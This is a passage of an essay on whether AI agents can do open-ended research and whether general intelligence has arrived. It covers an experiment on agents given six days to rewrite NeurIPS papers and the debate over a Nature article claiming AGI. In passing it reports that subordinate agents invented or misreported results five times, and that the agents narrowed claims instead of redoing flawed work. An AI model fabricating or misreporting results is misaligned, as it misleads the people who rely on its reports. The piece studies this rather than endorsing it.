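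Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether models could do more of this themselves. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the expected data.

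For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power for experiments, and web access. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers from 1 to 6, as conference reviewers do, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The agents' early hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the authors' first ideas.

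But they tested those hypotheses on small samples of hand-picked or artificial data and abandoned them too soon. The agent working on the second question rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

The agents were much better at correcting false results than errors of judgement. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent had invented or misreported a result, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught all five. The agents knew about many of their errors of judgement, because an AI reviewer rejected every draft and identified many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again, although both had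 more than half of their $3,000 left at the end.

The agents lacked a sense of which experiments would settle the question and when to give up on an approach. This isn't quite the failure that critics of plausible text would predict, because the papers didn't even look right. The writing was so dense that the reviewers struggled to find out what the agents had done. The agents also reported their negative results when they could have made up positive ones.

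Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the work they graded. Nobody tested how a human researcher would have done in six days, and the original authors had taken months. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A repeat of the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, but both models are older than Astra.

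Still, there are good reasons to expect research judgement to lag behind mathematics and programming. To train a model to make good decisions, developers have to know which decisions were good. A test suite can grade a program in minutes, but it may take years to discover whether a research question was worth asking. Developers can use experts' opinions instead, but that brings back the problem that human approval rewards whatever is persuasive. There is also no equivalent of Lean to reject bad attempts once the model is in use.

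LeCun's formula also becomes more relevant here, because a model can't correct an error it doesn't detect. Suppose a project involves 100 decisions and a model gets 5% of them wrong. If it detects and corrects 99% of its errors, it has a 95% chance of finishing the project with no errors left. If it detects and corrects only half of them, the chance is 8%.

It is also hard to tell how well a model is doing in such fields. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. So when a paper written by an AI is accepted, that is weak evidence that the paper is good.

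AI reviewers might eventually provide the missing check, and developers could then use the reviewers' verdicts as a training reward. Kirgis and colleagues could not establish whether their AI reviewer was good enough for this. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. In physics, chemistry and biology, experiments provide a check, but as Inc. Russia points out, AI can't shorten the time a real experiment takes.

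### Has general intelligence already arrived?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued that it does. They start from the informal idea of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They think critics demand more of machines than of people. No person knows everything or is good at every task, so in their view an AI system shouldn't have to meet that standard.

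Chen and colleagues use three tiers of evidence for general intelligence, according to Erika Johnson, writing for their university. The lowest is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The next is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. Chen and colleagues held that the best language models had already reached the first two tiers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes their case stronger than it was in February, although a mathematician shared the work.

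*Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026) also objects to critics who predict failure just beyond whatever models can currently do. According to a page of extracts, it calls such hypotheses "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". The complaint is fair to make about anyone who predicted that models would fail on new problems and now says those problems don't count, but it doesn't apply to critics who never made performance the standard.

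In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects, much as Block did, that a lookup table could also do any task that involves typing. He says we credit other people with intelligence partly because we know they are using human brains. The same behaviour from a computer may have a different explanation.

Maudlin's lookup table shows that intelligence can't be *defined* as behaviour. But he accepts that behaviour can be evidence for intelligence, provided we also consider what else we know about the system. A lookup table can't contain a proof that nobody has found, so new proofs count against the idea that the models succeed by looking up answers. So do the studies of Claude's internal calculations. Neither kind of evidence shows that the models think as people do, which Maudlin could still require.

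Another commenter, Daniel Story, finds an inconsistency in the Nature article. Its definition refers to the tasks that humans can do. Yet when critics mention tasks that require a body, Chen and colleagues accuse them of "anthropocentric bias" and argue that a disembodied alien who answered questions by radio would still be intelligent. Story replies that the alien might be intelligent without meeting their definition of *general* intelligence.

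LeCun's current objection also concerns the physical world. When Elon Musk said that the Riemann proof showed superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that there are still no cars that can drive themselves everywhere, though most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours, and that robots can't do what an eight-year-old can do without training. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a reader who replied that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. LeCun's comparison is a serious objection if AGI means learning any human skill as efficiently as a human. It matters much less to Chen and colleagues, who regard motor skills as separate from intelligence.

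Company leaders have mostly avoided committing to a definition of AGI. After Astra's release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither specified a definition or a test.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, says in *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) that models now need specialist know-how, "plumbing, and experimentation", rather than more intelligence, to greatly surpass people in every field. By Legg and Hutter's definition, though, an agent that achieves less because it can't run the right experiments is less intelligent for that reason. The post on *Turing cycles* (2026) disputes some details of the Nature article but objects more to the question itself, and criticizes the article for switching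 from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence" as if they were the same.

Legg apparently still thinks AGI is yet to come. In late November 2026, after the Riemann proof, Inc. Russia reported that he had raised his estimate of the probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.
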